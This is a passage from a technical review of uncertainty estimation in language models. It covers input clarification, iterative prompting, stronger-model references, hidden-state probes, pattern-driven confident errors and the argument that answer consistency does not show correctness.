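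No method was best throughout. Asking for a probability worked best for Qwen when unclear questions were included, with a score of 0.56 against 0.44 for the next method, but it was among the weaker methods for Llama. Goloburda and colleagues link this to model size, which is hard to establish from three models by three companies. Counting distinct meanings led on the full mixture for Gemma and Qwen. That lead may be partly an artefact, because whole-number counts can tie and the rejection score depends on how one orders tied answers. By rank correlation, which treats ties evenly, counting meanings fell behind mean token entropy for Qwen, at 0.33 against 0.38.

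A single score based on an answer's probability is not enough for a chatbot to decide whether to give the answer or look it up. If a model has learned four equally good answers to a question and gives each a probability of 25%, each answer has a score $-\ln p$ of 1.386. The score is the same if only one of four candidates is right and the model gives each 25% because it hasn't learned which. The chatbot can give any of the four answers in the first case, but should look the answer up in the second.

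These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Goloburda and colleagues note that commercial systems may have built-in ways of asking for clarification, so the low rates here may not apply to them.

### Clarifying the question

If an unclear question causes the doubt, the doubt should disappear once the question is clear. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, built a method on this idea. One language model writes several clarifications of the question, and another answers each clarified version several times. For "Who is the president of this country?", the clarifications name different countries. If $C$ is the clarification and $\bar p$ is the average of the answer distributions $p_C$, then

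$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{I(Y;C)}_{\text{disagreement between clarifications}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[H(p_C)\big]}_{\text{doubt left after clarifying}} .$$

This is the same split as for an ensemble, with clarifications in place of members, but here disagreement counts as ambiguity. With two possible answers and two clarifications, it works like this:

| Situation | Answers under each clarification | Disagreement | Doubt left |
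|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question, known facts | 100/0 and 0/100 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Clear question, unknown fact | 50/50 and 50/50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Unclear question, shaky facts | 90/10 and 10/90 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| Clear question, two right answers | 50/50 and 50/50 | 0 | 0.693 |

In the last row, the request to name one side in the Civil War needs no clarification, so the method would treat a valid even split between the two answers as ignorance. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of the remaining doubt assumes that ambiguity comes only from unclear input, and they focus on the disagreement term.

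Hou and colleagues tested with GPT-3.5 how well this term tells ambiguous questions from clear ones, using 200 questions from AmbigQA. Asking the model directly how ambiguous a question was gave a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and input clarification gave 0.72. With clarifications written by people, the score rose to 0.90. The main weakness is therefore finding the right clarifications, which may require looking up facts. Few users would notice, for instance, that the lowest number on the FM dial depends on the country.

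Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, kept the clarifications but measured the spread of answers differently. Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, although "somewhat high" is closer to "extremely high" than to "low". Their method scores the similarity of each pair of answers from 0 to 1, puts the scores in a matrix, divides the matrix by the number of answers and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$, so the entropy is 0 for identical answers, 0.325 for a similarity of 0.8 and 0.693 for unrelated answers.

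The table compares both methods on AmbigQA and on AmbigInst, a set of deliberately vague instructions that Hou and colleagues created with ChatGPT:

| Model answering | Data | Semantic entropy | Input clarification | Graded similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AmbigQA | 0.55 | 0.72 | |
| GPT-3.5 | AmbigInst | 0.66 | 0.81 | |
| Phi-4 | AmbigQA | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | AmbigInst | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
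| Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigQA | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Clarification clearly helps to find ambiguity, and grading similarity helps further when the vagueness is obvious. On the real questions in AmbigQA, the gain was modest for Phi-4 and close to zero for Llama 4 Maverick. Graded similarity also takes a lot of computation, since a question may need up to ten clarifications with ten answers each. Neither study measured how well the doubt left after clarification tracks ignorance. Walha and colleagues scored only the ambiguity term and the total, and Hou and colleagues illustrated the remaining doubt with examples.

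### Suggesting an answer

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in 2024, which adds a possible answer to the prompt without changing the question. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between two names. If the split stays even after the prompt mentions one of them, the model may have learned that both are right. If the mentioned name now gets 90% of the answers, the model probably never learned the answer.

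The argument uses the same fact as pair prediction, that two people who answer independently do not influence each other. The true probability of a pair of answers is therefore the product of the single probabilities. Let $q(y_1,y_2)$ be the model's probability of giving $y_1$ and then, with $y_1$ in the prompt, $y_2$. The mutual information between the two answers is the smallest divergence of $q$ from any pair of independent answers, and the truth is one such pair, so

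$$I_q(Y_1;Y_2) \;\leq\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y_1,y_2)\,\|\,p^*(y_1)\,p^*(y_2)\big).$$

In the example, the mutual information is 0 if the suggestion changes nothing and 0.368 if suggesting either name raises its probability from 50% to 90%. The model's error on pairs of answers, measured by a divergence with the distributions in the reverse of the usual order, must be at least as large as the mutual information. Calculating this bound does not require knowing $p^*$.

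A low value is weaker evidence, because a lower bound of zero does not rule out a large error. For example, a model that answers "Russia" every time because of a surname may ignore every suggestion. A high value can also mislead, because chatbots may agree with a user because they have learned to defer, or avoid repeating an answer already in the prompt. Unlike a pair-trained network, an ordinary chatbot has not learned from real pairs how much one answer should affect the next. This may be one reason the method did poorly on MAQA\*.

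### A better model as the reference

One could also estimate $p^*$ with a stronger model, such as the much larger language model used in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). If the larger model is confident where the smaller one is uncertain, the smaller one lacked knowledge. If both are uncertain, the text itself may be unpredictable.

Suppose a small model gives "Reykjavik" a probability of 50% after "The capital of Iceland is", and a large one gives it 99%. If we use the large model's distribution as $p^*$ and assume there is only one other possible answer, the small model's epistemic uncertainty is 0.637. After "Her favourite colour was", both models may split evenly between red and blue, in which case the small model's epistemic uncertainty is zero. The study also trained simple readouts of the small model's hidden layers to predict where the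 large model would be more confident, and they worked well. If such a readout is reliable, the large model is needed only to train it.

However, the large model is only a stand-in, so anything it has not learned counts as unpredictable. The two models may also learn the same spurious pattern and both answer "Russia", as the members of an ensemble can.

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, replaced the larger model with an imaginary one, the same model given the best possible prompt. Both versions have the same output weights $W$ and differ only in their last hidden states, $h^*$ and $h$. No score can differ between them by more than $\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$, and log-probabilities differ by at most twice the largest difference in scores. The divergence therefore has an upper limit:

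$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ideal}}\,\|\,p) \;\leq\; 2\,\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\| .$$

Nobody can find the best prompt, so Bakman and colleagues guessed that three features would account for most of the gap when a model answers from a document: reliance on the document, comprehension of it, and honesty. They used a few labelled examples to find a direction for each feature, then scored answers using three simple products of these directions with the model's hidden states. This raised the rejection score by up to 0.13 over the best earlier methods.

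The choice of three features is a hypothesis. The bound is sound, but it only limits the distance between the model and a well-prompted version of the same model. A realistic prompt would not supply every fact missing from the training data unless it contained the answer. The method is therefore better suited to a model that misreads a document than to one that has never learned which language people speak in Jammu.

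### Signals before the answer

A model's internal computation may show uncertainty that does not appear in its answer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, distinguish four places to look for it. A model's components write updates, the updates add up to a hidden state, the hidden state determines the token probabilities, and those determine how often each meaning occurs. Each step can lose information but cannot add any. For example, different sets of updates can add up to the same hidden state, and different sentences can have the same meaning.

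To see how much the losses matter, they trained readouts to predict whether an answer was right, starting with meanings and adding the earlier stages one by one. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the results were:

| Information available to the readout | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings of 20 sampled answers | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| Token probabilities added | 0.929 | 0.899 |
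| Hidden states added | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| Component updates added | 0.960 | 0.913 |

Extra information cannot make an ideal readout worse, so Qwen's small drop in the last row shows that a real readout may fail to use the information it is given. The hidden states helped most with confident errors, where help is most needed, but every readout did worse as the model's confidence rose. On multiple-choice questions, where every answer is a single letter, the four stages were almost equally informative.

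Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, found a larger advantage on TriviaQA. They had four models answer each question and then judge their own answers, and trained a readout on the models' internal activity during both steps. The readout predicted whether answers were correct with scores from 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. Part of this gain may come from training on labelled answers, which semantic entropy doesn't need.

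Neither study shows that hidden states separate ignorance from ambiguity. Both predict whether an answer is correct, and Liang and colleagues explicitly set aside the two kinds of uncertainty. A readout that predicts a mistake could be responding to a missing fact, an unclear question or just a difficult subject.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found more specific signals for names using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many separate features. Some features responded to people and things the model could recall facts about, and others to those it could not. Strengthening the first set could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar names, while strengthening the second could make it refuse to answer questions about familiar ones.

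*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes how such features might produce an error. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of features favours declining to answer by default, and features for familiar names suppress that group. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. The researchers' explanation is that the familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper of his.

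An example with invented numbers shows how familiarity can be mistaken for knowledge. Suppose declining to answer has a score of 3 and the model's best guess at a title has a score of 1. Softmax then gives declining a probability of 88% and the guess 12%. If a familiar name lowers the score for declining to −1, the guess rises to 88%, although the model has no more information about who wrote the paper. A system that checked only whether the name was familiar would approve the answer, which is the same weakness that distance scores had with scan C.

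### Errors that a pattern supports

A familiar name can lead a model to a confident error, and so can a familiar kind of name. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created 20,000 fictional people with six attributes each, including a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on descriptions of half the people and kept the other half for tests.

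At $\rho = 0$, a surname is no help in answering questions about someone the model has never read about, so a good model should be unsure. At $\rho = 0.9$, the answer that goes with the surname is right just over 90% of the time. A model that gives this answer a probability of 90% is calibrated over all the new people, but it is just as confident about the nearly one in ten for whom the answer is wrong.

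Wang and colleagues tested detectors that used token probabilities, entropy, attention or a readout of a hidden layer. Some worked well at $\rho = 0$, but most performed poorly at $\rho = 0.9$. The researchers saw the same decline when they added the fictional people to an existing model with 1.7 billion weights. They also trained models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. With stronger correlations, the models did this less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they had been trained on. Models with 100 million to 1 billion weights all had this problem.

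Their theorem suggests why this is hard to avoid. It assumes that inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere, with two regions where labels are 99% predictable and a third where they are random. Under technical assumptions, a model can memorise every training example, including the noise, and still give new inputs in the predictable regions scores of nearly 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1, so any fixed confidence threshold below 0.98 accepts these inputs even though they are new. A model that responded only to exact training examples would identify every new input as new, but it couldn't generalise.

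The theorem applies equally to valid and spurious patterns, because its setup does not specify which kind the model has learned. A model that recognises "-kov" as a clue to nationality is doing the same kind of thing as one that recognises a verb ending as a clue to tense. Lin and colleagues made the same point about images with their example of two histories.

Wang and colleagues could not set $\rho$ for real models, so they took short factual questions from SimpleQA and measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. If the question's subject appears in 100 articles, the answer in 50 and both in 30, the overlap is 30 out of the 120 articles that mention either one, or 0.25. For GPT-5 and other models, stated confidence and agreement among ten answers both rose with this overlap. For GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model with 30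 billion weights, the detectors became worse as the overlap grew, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest fifth.

Overlap is only a rough measure of spurious patterns, because a person's real birthplace also tends to appear in articles about them. But the result shows that detectors perform poorly when a wrong answer is closely associated with the question. The evidence about GPT-5 is narrower, since Wang and colleagues could test only its stated confidence and its consistency.

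Models can make confident errors even when they have the relevant knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that models could answer correctly and changed the prompts slightly, and the models then gave some wrong answers with high certainty. More training on the same facts would not obviously prevent such errors, because the models had already learned those facts. The errors fit none of the three sources neatly, although an unhelpful association with the new wording might explain some of them.

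### Consistency and correctness

Such errors are the main evidence in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026), which argues more broadly that the usual uncertainty methods for language models measure how consistent a model's answers are and cannot show whether they are right. Besides semantic entropy, these include graph methods, which estimate the number of different meanings from the similarities between answers. If a model gives the same false answer ten times, there is only one meaning, as there would be if the answer were true.

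They make the same criticism of methods that ask a model whether its own answer is true. Their evidence is a plot in which the hidden states for high and low ratings form separate clusters. This is less convincing, because any property that is easy to read from a hidden state will separate the states in a similar way. The plot therefore does not show that the model is measuring how typical its answer is.

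Chen and colleagues also compared the 10% of questions that each of three methods rated most doubtful. For any two methods, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either was between 0.08 and 0.22. Random lists would give about 0.05. The methods share some information, but a user who switched from one to another would get a very different set of warnings. Settings also matter, because if a model always gives its most likely answer, all the samples are identical and every answer looks certain.

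Defenders can reply that consistency predicts correctness quite well. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on trivia, arithmetic and programming, and two that measure agreement among answers did best overall. Chen and colleagues argue that such averages hide the errors that matter, as an example shows. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, with the same answer in every sample. Of its 300 wrong answers, 240 vary from sample to sample and 60 never do. Consistency then separates right from wrong with an excellent score of 0.90, but it misses all 60 stable errors. Someone who trusts only the consistent answers will be wrong about 8% of the time.

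That is still much better than the 30% error rate without a filter, so consistency is useful evidence, though not proof, that an answer is right. A strict Bayesian might add that a measure of belief should be high whenever the model is confident, even if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues accept this for research but argue that people who rely on a chatbot need to know whether it is right, which is hard to dispute in medicine and law.

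They propose tougher tests, and the same example shows that the choice of test matters. One test counts the errors a method catches while raising a false alarm on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. Consistency would catch 80% of the errors with no false alarms, so it would again look excellent. Another test, which would expose the problem, scores a method only on the answers it rates as most certain. Consistency would score 0.50 on the 760 consistent answers, no better than chance.

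Chen and colleagues exempt two methods, ensembles of separately trained models and readouts trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong, and they recommend the second. Marked answers add information from outside the model, but one of the detectors that failed for Wang and colleagues was a readout of this kind. When nine in ten people fit the pattern in their surnames, a readout has few examples showing that the pattern can mislead. To catch the error about Dimitar Malinkov, it would probably need marked answers about many people whose surnames point to the wrong country.
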